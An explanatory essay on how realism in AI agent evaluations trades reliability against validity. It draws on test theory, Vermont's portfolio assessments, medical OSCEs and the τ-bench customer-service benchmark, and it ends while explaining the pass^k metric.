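# Reliability and validity when AI systems are evaluated in realistic settings

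## What reliability and validity mean, and why realism could trade one for the other

An AI evaluation gives a system tasks, records what the system does and turns the record into a score. Developers use these scores to compare models, buyers use them to choose products, and lawmakers use them in regulation. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

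Many benchmarks consist of short questions with an answer key. But language models now also work as agents, using software tools over many steps to finish a job, and evaluators have built tests that resemble the job itself. A realistic test should be a better guide to how a system will behave in use, but it is harder to run the same way twice, and somebody often has to judge the result. Realism might therefore increase validity but reduce reliability. Educational and psychological testers have argued over these two properties of measurement for a century.

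A hypothetical firm wants an AI agent to book its suppliers' invoices and has two ways to test the candidates. The first is a quiz of 200 multiple-choice questions on bookkeeping rules, which a program marks. The second is a set of 20 month-end jobs from the firm's past, with blurry scans, contradictory supplier emails and a copy of the ledger. An accountant reviews the agent's work on these jobs.

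Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when somebody repeats it with changes that should not matter, such as other tasks, runs, graders or occasions. If the firm draws another 200 questions from the same pool and the candidates come out in the same order with nearly the same scores, the quiz is reliable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable even though its readings are wrong. Validity is how far evidence supports the meaning and use that people give a score. The firm mainly wants to know whether to let an agent work on its ledger, and a perfectly repeatable quiz about bookkeeping could still offer little help with that decision.

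### A reliable test of an erratic agent

In measurement, reliability is a property of the test, but engineers also use the word for a property of the agent, which causes confusion. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies it to several traits: whether an agent behaves the same on repeated runs of the same task, withstands reworded instructions, can predict when it is likely to fail, and keeps its failures small. A clearer name for the first trait is agent consistency.

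Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on two benchmarks, five times per task. For each task they took the share *p* of runs that succeeded, computed (2*p* − 1)², and averaged the results over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on that task, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose two invoice agents both have a success rate of 60%. The first gets the same 60% of jobs right every time, so its true consistency is 1. The second has a 60% chance of success on every job, so its true consistency is 0.04. The firm could avoid giving the first agent the jobs it always fails, but it couldn't do this for the second, because that agent is equally likely to fail at any job.

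Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency across runs was low for all the models they tested and improved little over 24 months of releases. This finding is useful only if the measurement is reliable, meaning that new runs on similar tasks would give about the same consistency figure. A good test can therefore reliably show that an agent is inconsistent. But if evaluators run each task only once, an inconsistent agent's score depends partly on luck, which makes the test less reliable. Running each task more times fixes this problem without making the agent more consistent.

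Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that an agent can perform consistently within one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions) even when its rank against other agents depends heavily on which scaffold the evaluators chose.

### Validity belongs to a claim

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American professional bodies AERA, APA and NCME, ties validity to an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Calling a benchmark "valid" is therefore incomplete, because the same score can support one claim and fail to support another. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might conclude from its score that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which is a fairly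 small inference, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which is a much larger one and needs much more evidence.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, sorted that evidence into predictive, concurrent, content and construct validity, and later writers usually merge the predictive and concurrent kinds under the heading "criterion". *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the resulting scheme to agents. For the invoice agent it works out like this:

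- Content evidence concerns coverage. A quiz with no question about duplicate invoices leaves out part of the job, perhaps because that part is awkward to put into multiple choice.
- Criterion evidence compares the score with something outside the test that the firm already cares about, such as the errors that auditors find in the books at the same time (concurrent) or in the following quarter (predictive).
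- Construct evidence concerns the ability that the test is meant to measure, which testers call the construct. Scores should go along with other measures of bookkeeping skill, and should not go along with things that have nothing to do with it, such as how fluently the agent writes its cover notes.

Theorists have long disagreed about whether these are three validities or three sorts of evidence for one. Shepard (2016) defends the unified view in the Standards, and counts it as progress that theorists stopped matching each kind of test with a single type of validity, such as content validity for school tests and prediction for others. Salaudeen and colleagues keep the types apart because a narrow claim satisfies some of them trivially, which lets the evaluator concentrate on the rest. Both views start from the claim, which is what matters for most decisions about an AI system. The unified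 view has the advantage of stopping evaluators from establishing only the easiest type of validity.

A construct can also have several distinct parts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that an agent's "success" includes at least whether it handled the task, whether it respected policy, and whether it was right to commit to an action at all. An invoice agent might book the correct sum but skip the required approval, on a bill it should have queried. Two graders could each give this case the same grade every time and still disagree with each other, because one checks the sum and the other checks the approval.

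Realism helps mostly with content validity, because a test built from realistic month-end jobs covers the work those jobs involve. It also reduces the extrapolation needed to get from a score to a claim about the agent. Criterion evidence still requires someone to compare the scores with how the agent performs once it is at work.

### What random error does to a correlation

The classical model of testing has one line:

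observed score = true score + error

"True score" is a slightly treacherous name. It means the average that an agent would get over endless repetitions of the test, and a mistake that recurs in every repetition is part of it. If the error is random and unrelated to the true score, the two variances add up, and reliability is the true share of the total:

reliability = V(true score) / [V(true score) + V(error)]

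where V stands for the variance across the systems tested. With a reliability of 0.95, noise makes up 5% of the variance in scores. The coefficient also gives an error bar for each score, namely the spread of the scores times √(1 − reliability). In the Stanford AIMS Lab's example, scores with a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90 carry a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95% interval around each model runs about 3.2 points either way. On a crowded leaderboard that covers a lot of neighbours.

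Now let the firm check its test against an outcome, say the quality of the books after six months. Random error in the test has nothing to do with that outcome, so it leaves the covariance between test and outcome where it was. But it widens the spread of the test scores, and a correlation divides the covariance by the spread. The correlation therefore shrinks by the ratio of the true spread to the observed spread, which is the square root of the reliability. Hardy and colleagues state the same relation from the other side: under this model, reliability equals the squared correlation between observed scores and the scores that one would get over all the conditions of interest. Noise in the outcome measure does the same damage again. Testers call the whole effect attenuation:

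observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome measure)

The following example uses invented numbers for the firm's two tests and assumes for now that the firm can measure the outcome perfectly, so the outcome's reliability is 1.

| Test | Reliability | True correlation with the outcome | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised quiz | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 × √0.95 = 0.49 |
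| Realistic jobs | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.9 × √0.60 = 0.70 |

The noisy test predicts outcomes much better than the quiz. Squaring the correlations shows that the test accounts for 49% of the variance in outcomes and the quiz for 24%. The quiz would predict better only if the test's reliability fell below about 0.29. Making the quiz perfectly reliable would raise its correlation with outcomes only from 0.49 to 0.50. If the firm measured the quality of its books with a reliability of 0.5, the correlations would drop to 0.34 for the quiz and 0.49 for the test, but the test would still predict better.

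This result depends on the true correlation of 0.9, however, and the firm was not given that figure. If realism had raised the true correlation only to 0.6, the realistic jobs would have a predictive correlation of 0.46, lower than the quiz's. A less reliable test can therefore be the better one, but whether a particular realistic test is better depends on a true correlation that evaluators of AI systems rarely know.

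Attenuation also means that no test can be expected to correlate with anything above the square root of its reliability. In this sense, the Stanford AIMS Lab calls reliability necessary for validity, since scores that are pure noise carry no information about the model. Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied to an article by Pamela Moss that asked whether validity can exist without reliability. He answered that it can if reliability means only certain standard coefficients, such as the correlation between two raters, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the inference at hand. For example, an air-crash investigation has no test–retest coefficient, but people are right to act on its findings if it is done well.

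### Tasks, graders and the generalizability coefficient

The classical model throws every kind of error into one bin. That is a nuisance for anyone who wants to reduce it, since the cure for a bad sample of tasks is different from the cure for a moody grader. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed from the 1960s, splits the bin. It calls each condition that could have been different a facet: the task, the grader, the run, the day. When every system attempts every task and every grader marks all of the work, the reliability of the ranking is the generalizability coefficient:

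V(system) / [V(system) + V(system×task)/n_tasks + V(system×grader)/n_graders + V(residual)/(n_tasks × n_graders)]

V(system) is the variance due to real differences between agents, which is what the firm wants to measure. V(system×task) arises because an agent may be unusually good at some tasks, such as foreign-currency invoices, so its ranking depends on how many of those the firm happened to pick. V(system×grader) arises because one accountant likes a particular agent's tidy notes and another does not. The residual is the remaining variance. The last three terms are errors, and each shrinks only as the number it is divided by grows.

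The formula rightly omits task difficulty and grader severity, because a hard task or a severe grader lowers every agent's score without changing their order. They count as errors once the firm sets a pass mark or lets different graders mark different agents. If the agent does each job once and three accountants mark the result, all three see the same lucky or unlucky run. This run-to-run luck is therefore included in the system×task term, and adding more accountants doesn't reduce it.

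Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows how much the separate divisors matter. The study had nine model judges (language models that act as graders) score 42 systems on prompts from several benchmarks, including MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. With a single judge, n_graders stays at 1, so it follows algebraically that the coefficient can never exceed V(system) / [V(system) + V(system×grader)], however many questions the evaluator adds. On MT-Bench that ceiling was 0.60. It rose to 0.80 when the calculation included only the six current-generation judges, so its height depends a good deal on which judges are included.

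Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit on reliability in agent leaderboards, caused by scaffolds instead of judges. They analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. The benchmarks from the main leaderboard rank complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, with reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99. When the same data are used to rank the underlying models regardless of scaffold, the range is 0.15 to 0.84. A buyer who will deploy exactly the system on the leaderboard can therefore trust the order, but it is often too unreliable for a researcher who wants to know which model is better. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the model-level reliability by at most about 0.10.

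Reliability is a share, so it depends on how much the candidates really differ as well as on the size of the errors. If all the candidates do equally well on a test, its reliability is low, however careful the procedure. The Stanford AIMS Lab makes this point about saturated benchmarks: once the best models can solve every item, the test no longer separates them, even if its overall coefficient, computed over weak and strong models together, is still high. The firm's quiz may have reached 0.95 on a field that included some very weak agents, and the figure could be much lower among the three finalists.

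### Why 90% agreement can be poor

When graders give verdicts such as pass and fail, evaluators usually report how often two of them agree. The raw figure flatters. Suppose that two accountants each pass 90 of 100 jobs and agree on 90 of them. Had they handed out their verdicts at random, at the same rates, they would both have passed 81% of the jobs (0.9 × 0.9) and both failed 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so chance alone would have produced 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa takes that out:

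kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two accountants, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Both accountants pass 85 jobs, both fail 5, and they disagree on the other 10. Kappa is low because each accountant fails only five of the ten jobs that the other fails. This matters most if the firm mainly wants to catch bad bookkeeping.

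Kappa depends on the pass rate, so comparing it between studies is risky. Two graders who each pass half of the jobs and agree on 90% of them have a kappa of 0.80. For marks on a scale, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 1 and 2. A related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, can handle many graders and missing marks. All these coefficients measure only consistency across graders, so even a kappa of 0.9 doesn't show whether twenty other jobs would have produced the same winner.

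### Three ways in which realism could cost reliability

The claim that greater validity means lower reliability combines three mechanisms that can occur separately. People who design tests for humans encountered all three long before AI evaluators did.

Subjective grading is the most obvious way realism could reduce reliability. Realistic work rarely has one right answer, so a person or a model has to judge it, and judges differ in severity and taste. When practitioners rated the items of *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, differences in rater severity accounted for 27% to 33% of the variance in ratings. If every judge rates everything, differences in severity don't affect rankings, but differences in taste still do. Both kinds of difference can change with the grading setup. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers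 on the same prompts, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

Uncontrolled conditions can make scores unreliable even when grading is perfect. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists prompts, sampling, tool versions and drift in the environment among the things that shift agent results, and identifies the open web and changing software as especially hard to reproduce. If a supplier's website is down when one candidate takes the test, that candidate's score partly reflects the outage. Standardisation is meant to prevent this by giving every system the same tasks, conditions and scoring rules, but realism tends to make it less strict. In the formula, each uncontrolled condition is another facet that interacts with the system, and an evaluator who has sampled the condition only once cannot estimate how large that interaction is.

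Then there is the bill. A month-end job takes longer to build, run and mark than a quiz question, so the same money buys fewer of them. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the effect of lengthening or shortening a test by a factor *K*:

new reliability = *K* × old reliability / [1 + (*K* − 1) × old reliability]

Under the Spearman-Brown formula, a 50-item test with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200, but would drop to 0.44 with ten. The formula assumes that the items are interchangeable. But a job with forty separate entries to get right may carry far more information than one multiple-choice question, so a test of twenty jobs could be more reliable than a test of twenty questions.

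Realistic evaluations don't have to involve any of the three mechanisms, so the trade isn't necessary. The firm could have a program compare the final ledger with the correct entries, freeze the supplier emails, or pay for 200 jobs, and the tasks would look just as realistic. Short artificial prompts can also suffer badly from subjective grading, as MT-Bench does in Anand's data. But the remedies are not interchangeable, because if the problem is the graders, paying for more tasks will not lift reliability above the ceiling they set.

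### Repeatable and biased

The formulas cover only random error, which pushes scores up about as often as down and averages out as observations accumulate. Averaging does not remove bias. If a judge favours long answers on every repetition, that preference becomes part of the "true" score, which is only the average over repetitions. Reliability stays high, but the bias lowers the true correlation with the outcome, which no reliability study measures.

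In Anand's data, when the judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each one on a scale, the single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, close to perfect. In the same protocol, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. That gap is about 1.2 times the median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand recovered. Anand presented each pair in both orders, which made it possible to detect the effect and average it out. An evaluator who always put the new model first would get a highly repeatable result that overstated the new model's win rate.

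Graders can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a bias. Agreement between test items doesn't guarantee validity either. The Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a benchmark with an internal consistency coefficient of 0.95 might be measuring how much of the test leaked into the models' training data. The consistency score described earlier also has a small bias that persists when the evaluation is repeated. An agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true consistency of 0, but the formula gives it about 0.20 over many tasks, because five runs can't split evenly and chance streaks look like consistency. The bias preserves the order of agents tested with the same number of runs, so they can still be compared, but the scores themselves are inaccurate.

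Judges can look reliable because their judgements were never actually repeated. Anand's calls to the judges passed through a gateway that stored earlier responses, and at first 99.8% of the repeated judgements were exact copies. The judges looked perfectly consistent, but almost none of the repeated requests had reached them.

If one accountant at the firm grades all the jobs and likes tidy notes, the grades can't show whether one agent did better work or just wrote tidier notes. Repeating the test with the same accountant will reproduce this bias. A second accountant with different habits might reveal it, as might the state of the books six months later.

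## Performance tests for people in schools and medicine

Around 1990 several American states, including California, Connecticut, Maryland and Vermont, began trying essays, practical tasks and portfolios (collections of a pupil's work) alongside or in place of multiple-choice tests. Reformers wanted to know whether pupils could apply what they had learned to unfamiliar problems. They also expected teachers to teach whatever the state tested, so they thought testing problem-solving would lead to more lessons in it. The new tests cost more and needed human graders, and few of the people running them reported whether the graders agreed. Of the 46 portfolio assessments found in a 1993 database, only 13 came with figures on agreement, according to a research review from ASCD, an association of educators.

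### Vermont's portfolios

Vermont took its portfolio programme statewide in the 1991–92 school year, in mathematics and writing, for grades 4 and 8 (roughly ages nine and thirteen). Committees of mostly volunteer teachers wrote the guidelines and rubrics. In mathematics, each pupil picked five to seven best pieces, and teachers from elsewhere graded every piece on seven criteria, each with a four-point scale. In writing, each pupil picked one best piece, and the graders gave five marks to that piece and five to the rest of the portfolio as a whole. The pupil's own teacher graded the writing first, and volunteer teachers regraded a sample. Alongside the portfolios, the state ran Uniform Tests, in which every pupil answered the same questions. The Uniform Test in writing also consisted of essays graded by people, which makes it a useful comparison for the writing portfolios.

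Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues (1993) evaluated the program's first year for the research institute RAND in *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program*. They correlated the marks that two graders gave to the same work. The correlation for a single criterion averaged between 0.33 and 0.43, depending on the subject and grade, compared with 0.75 and 0.67 for the uniform writing test. Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1993) calculated in *Can Portfolios Assess Student Performance and Influence Instruction?* that adding up all the marks in a portfolio would have raised the correlation to between 0.49 and 0.60, but the state wanted separate marks so that teachers could use them as feedback.

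Raw agreement sometimes looked much better. On one eighth-grade mathematics criterion, two graders agreed on the marks of 89% of pupils. But nearly all pupils got the lowest mark, so pairing the marks at random would have produced 85% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.26.

Teachers graded children's essays fairly consistently on the uniform test, so human judgement alone doesn't explain Vermont's figures. Koretz and colleagues could only suggest causes. Mathematics graders had to keep 28 scale points in mind. Many writing teachers had apparently heard in training that one point out was close enough, which is a large error on a four-point scale. The tasks also varied. In 57 mathematics portfolios from three schools, there were about 80 different tasks, and only two appeared in more than one school. Graders of a uniform essay can practise on sample answers to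 the same question, but portfolio graders had to apply general criteria to tasks they had never seen, and they applied them differently.

Rothman (1992) reported that Koretz called the scores essentially meaningless, and the RAND team urged the state to publish results only for Vermont as a whole. Statewide averages covered enough pupils to be precise, with a margin of error of about 0.05 points on the four-point scale in fourth-grade mathematics. But the state couldn't publish the statewide share of pupils at each mark, because random error spreads marks out and puts too many pupils at the extremes. On one criterion, 17% of fourth-graders received a 2, but Koretz and colleagues estimated the true share at about 8%. School averages were also unusable, but mainly because many Vermont schools are tiny.

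For the second year, the state brought the graders to a single site for five days. Twice a day they marked pieces that already had agreed scores, then discussed where they had gone wrong. Koretz, Klein and colleagues (1993), in *Interim Report*, compared the correlations between graders for total scores:

| Total portfolio score | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
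| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Writing, grade 4 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Writing, grade 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Education Week (1993) reported that the state's education commissioner took the mathematics result as proof that training works, while the RAND researchers thought writing would not improve much unless the state changed the programme fundamentally. The writing graders had also worked at a single site and done the same drills, so something else was limiting the reliability of their scores. They agreed no better on the single best piece, which counts against one suspected cause, the lack of any rule for combining several different pieces into one mark. Education Week (1995) noted that the writing scores were not reliable enough to report below the state level until about 1995.

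Better grading did not make the mathematics scores very informative. The state planned to report averages for supervisory unions, which are administrative groupings of school districts. In grade 4, 48 of the 58 unions with enough data came within 0.1 points of the state average, and on a cautious estimate only five differed from it by more than chance. Only about 5% of the variance in scores was between unions, so even excellent graders would have found little difference between them.

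It was also unclear whether the portfolios measured what the state wanted. Koretz and colleagues corrected the first year's correlations for attenuation by random error and looked for the patterns expected of a valid test. Scores on mathematics portfolios should correlate more strongly with the uniform mathematics test than with the uniform writing test, but mostly they didn't. The correction is risky when error is this large, so this is weak evidence against the portfolios, but there was little evidence in their favour. Teachers also had different rules about revision and how much help a pupil could have. A polished piece might therefore reflect a teacher's generous rules, and this problem would remain even if graders agreed perfectly.

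The programme did better at changing teaching. Mathematics teachers reported spending more time on problem-solving, and about half of the schools where the researchers held interviews had already extended portfolios beyond the required grades or subjects. RAND's *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995) concluded that the programme had so far largely failed to produce good data about pupils but had promising effects on instruction. Those effects are evidence that the programme was beneficial, but they don't help anyone interpret a pupil's score.

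### Why more tasks can help more than more graders

Vermont's evaluators concentrated on graders because the graders disagreed so much. Klein et al. (1995), in *The Reliability of Mathematics Portfolio Scores*, noted that quality often varied greatly between the pieces in one pupil's portfolio. This variation is another source of error, because a score can depend on which pieces happen to be in the portfolio, even if the graders agree about each one.

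Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, measured both sources together. In their own science study, fifth- and sixth-graders used real equipment to find out which paper towel soaked up the most water, which electrical components were hidden in six "mystery boxes", and whether sow bugs preferred damp or dry, light or dark places. Scorers looked at each pupil's procedure as well as the conclusion. Shavelson and colleagues analysed these data alongside data from a set of mathematics tasks, California's statewide science assessment and two military studies, in which retired non-commissioned officers watched Marine riflemen and Navy machinist's mates do parts of their jobs.

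In all five data sets, the variance due to graders was close to zero. The largest source of error was the person-by-task interaction. Some pupils did well on the paper towels task and badly on the bugs task, and others did the reverse.

| Test | Person-by-task share of variance | Coefficient with one task and one grader | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science study | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
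| Mathematics study | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science assessment | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Extra graders would help very little here, because they leave the person-by-task term of the generalizability formula unchanged. In the science study, real differences between pupils made up about 15% of the variance and the person-by-task interaction 82%, which leaves about 3% for extra graders to reduce. Even infinitely many graders would barely raise the coefficient above 0.15, whereas a second task with the same single grader would raise it to about 0.26. Extra graders would help more in the California assessment, but infinitely many would still raise the coefficient only from 0.32 to about 0.38, while one more task would raise it to about 0.48. If the graders had disagreed as much as they did in Vermont, better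 grading could well have been the first priority.

Vermont's graders did not agree, but these graders did because they were marking known tasks, often with a scoring guide that listed the steps. For the military tasks, they only marked each step right or wrong. The work was practical and quite realistic, but every person faced the same problem, so trained graders knew what to look for.

Some reformers replied that the tasks were too different from one another. Shavelson and colleagues answered that even across the six mystery boxes, which are nearly identical, there was considerable variation in which pupils got which box right. Choosing more similar tasks might also leave out much of the subject, making the test more reliable only because it covered less of the construct. They preferred to sample more tasks, and pointed out that nobody is surprised when a multiple-choice science test needs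 40 questions. But performance tasks take longer than multiple-choice questions. California's took about 15 minutes each, so the eight needed for 0.80 would take a pupil two hours.

The measured task effect may partly reflect the occasion of testing, because most testers give each task once and can't tell a pupil who is bad at circuits from one who did badly on circuits that day. Shavelson returned to the question in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999), after Cronbach and others had pointed out the problem. In the 1993 work, which had already hinted at it, 26 pupils did two tasks in May and again in October. The stable person-by-task interaction accounted for 32% of the variance, and 59% came from pupils doing better on one task in May and on the other in October. The exact shares mean little, because there were so few pupils and most of them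 scored high. More tasks would reduce both kinds of error, but someone who wants to know *why* a pupil failed a task has to give it more than once.

To test whether a cheaper test could replace the practical work, Shavelson and colleagues gave 186 pupils two of the science tasks in four forms: with an observer watching, with a notebook that a grader read afterwards, as a computer simulation, and as short-answer questions. Notebook scores correlated with observers' scores at 0.84 for the mystery boxes and 0.71 for the bugs. The computer and short-answer versions matched the observed performance less well. The average correlation across all four forms was only 0.42, and Shavelson and colleagues concluded from this that the methods do not converge.

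That conclusion is probably too strong, because the 0.42 also reflects the error from having only two tasks. Based on their own variance figures, it would rise to about 0.86 if pupils did a very large number of tasks in each form. Some difference between the forms remains, especially for short answers, but much of the apparent disagreement comes from using so few tasks.

### Clinical stations and the checklist

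Medical schools had met the same problem earlier. In a traditional clinical examination, a student saw one or two patients and then answered an examiner's questions, so the result depended a lot on which patient and examiner the student got. *Assessment of Clinical Competence Using Objective Structured Examination* (Harden, Stevenson and colleagues, 1975) described an alternative in which students rotate through a series of stations. At one station a student might take a patient's history or do part of a physical examination, and at the next answer questions about the findings. Medical schools now call this an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Many stations use standardised patients, people who have learned to present the same complaint in the same way to every student.

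An OSCE uses more, shorter tasks instead of the long, untidy encounter with a real patient. Every candidate gets the same tasks for the same time, with a different examiner at each station. *Assessing Professional Competence* (Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) compared published reliability estimates for several kinds of examination by hours of testing. An hour of OSCE stations gave a coefficient of roughly 0.5, and it took about four hours to reach 0.8. Four hours allows 24 ten-minute stations, close to the 23 tasks that the science study needed. Multiple-choice papers did somewhat better, at about 0.6 for the first hour. Oral examinations look far more subjective but were about as reliable as the OSCE for the same testing time. These figures come from different examinations with different candidates, so small differences between them are not meaningful, but they suggest that an adequate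 sample of cases matters more than whether the format looks objective.

At each station the examiner can fill in a checklist (did the candidate ask about allergies?) or give a global rating, an overall judgement of how well the candidate did. Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998) compared the two methods on surgical trainees in *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales*. Global ratings by experts were more reliable from station to station and had better evidence of validity, even though checklists look more objective. Examiners' global ratings did not improve when they also completed a checklist.

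In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) had medical students, junior doctors and experienced family doctors interview standardised patients. The experienced doctors received the best global ratings but scored lower on the checklist than the less experienced groups. This is likely because an expert reaches the diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions, while a checklist gives a mark for every question asked. The study had only 42 participants, but the problem is serious because two examiners could agree on every checklist item and still rank the doctors in the wrong order.

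Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. *A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists Versus Global Rating Scales in Simulation-Based Assessment* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covered 45 simulation studies that used both checklists and global ratings. Graders agreed with each other about equally on both, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Global ratings were more consistent across stations, at 0.80 against 0.69 for checklists. The two kinds of score correlated at 0.76 and usually related similarly to other measures, such as a trainee's level of experience.

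Checklists therefore improve agreement between graders slightly at most, despite looking more objective, and global ratings are more consistent across tasks. That consistency could come from shared bias as well as from candidates' clinical skill. If examiners at every station favor a confident manner, a confident candidate will get consistently high global ratings for something other than clinical skill. Global ratings also require expert examiners. A checklist still makes sense where missing a step is dangerous in itself, because then the step is part of what the examiners want to measure.

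### Moss's case for readers who argue

All of these studies treat disagreement between graders as error. Pamela Moss challenged that in *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?* (1994). Testers normally have graders mark each piece of work separately, without knowing the pupil, and then check whether the marks match. Moss argued that this procedure favours standardised tests, because isolated graders agree most easily on those, and pushes schools away from portfolios and other work that pupils have shaped themselves.

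Moss's alternative came from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. She proposed that readers look at the whole collection of work and interpret each part in light of the rest. She also wanted to use the relevant knowledge of people who know the pupil and the classroom, which standard practice excludes. Readers who disagreed would argue from the evidence, revise their views, and look for more evidence if they still disagreed. University hiring committees already work this way. They read and debate the candidates' files, and nobody asks for the correlation between members' private scores. Moss wanted to keep the usual coefficients as one way to support an interpretation, but assessors could use or replace them depending on the purpose.

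In Vermont, pupils' own teachers, who had the most context, marked fourth-grade writing almost exactly as high on average as outside volunteers did. The feared favouritism didn't appear, which modestly supports using readers who know the pupils. Where a teacher and a volunteer disagreed about a pupil, the teacher may sometimes have been right. But the teachers may also have been too generous to some pupils and too harsh to others, which an average would hide. And if teachers disagree about what good work looks like, as Koretz and colleagues warned, their pupils get contradictory feedback.

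In his reply, Mislevy granted that the usual coefficients are sometimes the wrong tool, but he was concerned about what would replace them. Evidence can be mistaken, unrepresentative or even fraudulent, and a reader who accepts it uncritically might still reach the right conclusion by luck. Mislevy wouldn't call that conclusion valid, because validity covers the reasoning as well as the result. Moss's readers do examine the evidence critically, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. The remaining dispute is over how an outsider can tell whether the readers' debate was any good.

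A committee that talks until it agrees produces one judgement, and its members' final agreement is only weak evidence that another committee would reach the same view. The discussion may have corrected a careless reading, or the most senior person may simply have won. Recording separate marks before the discussion would help to tell these apart, and so would giving some of the same files to a second committee, which is a form of reliability study. Using a second committee costs more than correlating two sets of marks, and a state with thousands of portfolios could afford it only for a sample. *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio Assessment* (Schutz and Moss, 2004), a study of how readers judge teachers' portfolios, describes it as a central dilemma that agreement becomes harder to reach as readers have more material to consider.

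Moss's argument is strongest for decisions about one person, where the readers can ask for more evidence and the person can respond. It is much weaker for ranking schools, because each school would have its own readers, and nobody could tell whether a school ranked higher because it was better or because its readers were more generous. Debate also doesn't solve the task problem. Readers can discuss how a girl tested paper towels, but they would have to give her more tasks to find out whether she can do experiments in general.

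## Customer-service agents scored by the final state of a database

Vermont's graders disagreed partly because they had to apply general criteria to thousands of different pieces of work. In customer service, an evaluator can often do without graders. After an airline's agent has served a customer, the booking is either right or wrong, and a program can check it. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, built the benchmark *τ-bench* on this idea.

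### How a τ-bench task runs

The benchmark has two settings, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each has an invented database. The airline's holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A task runs like this:

1. The agent receives a policy document with the company's rules. The shop exchanges only delivered orders, for example, and only once.
2. The agent also receives tools, which are functions that read or change the database. The tools block some forbidden actions, such as paying with a card that isn't in the customer's profile. They don't block others. The agent has to work out for itself how many bags to charge for, given the customer's membership tier and cabin.
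3. A second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer. It follows a hidden script that sets out who the customer is and what they want, and it cannot see the agent's tool calls.
4. The two models exchange messages until the simulated user ends the conversation.
5. A program compares the final database with a stored correct one, and searches the agent's messages for any facts that the customer asked for. The agent scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise.

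In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only the return or only the exchange, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The only correct change to the database is the return of the water bottle, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". Any conversation that meets both conditions passes.

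This check works only if each task has exactly one correct final state. If the script left out how the customer wants to pay, the simulated user might choose a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next, and a faultless agent would fail one of the runs. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each task, read the conversations and rewrote the script until they found no ambiguity. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks that had little or no success.

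A person exercises judgement once, when writing the task, instead of every time an agent attempts it. If that person stores the wrong answer, the program will repeat the mistake in every run. The check is deterministic, so scoring the same finished conversation twice always gives the same result, which is partly why Rabanser and colleagues chose τ-bench for their study of agent consistency. A different and equally reasonable rule might still give different scores. *Measurement Without Validity* points out that inter-rater agreement is undefined with a single rule, because there is no second rater.

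### Success on every attempt

Runs of the same task can end differently because both models generate new messages each time. A company with thousands of similar requests needs an agent that gets them right every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt at every task has a pass^4 of 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

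Evaluators of coding agents often instead report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. That figure is useful if somebody can try several programs and keep the one that works, but an airline can't have its agent handle a customer's cancellation four times and keep the best result.

To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task *n* times, counts the successes *c*, and computes the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes:

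pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

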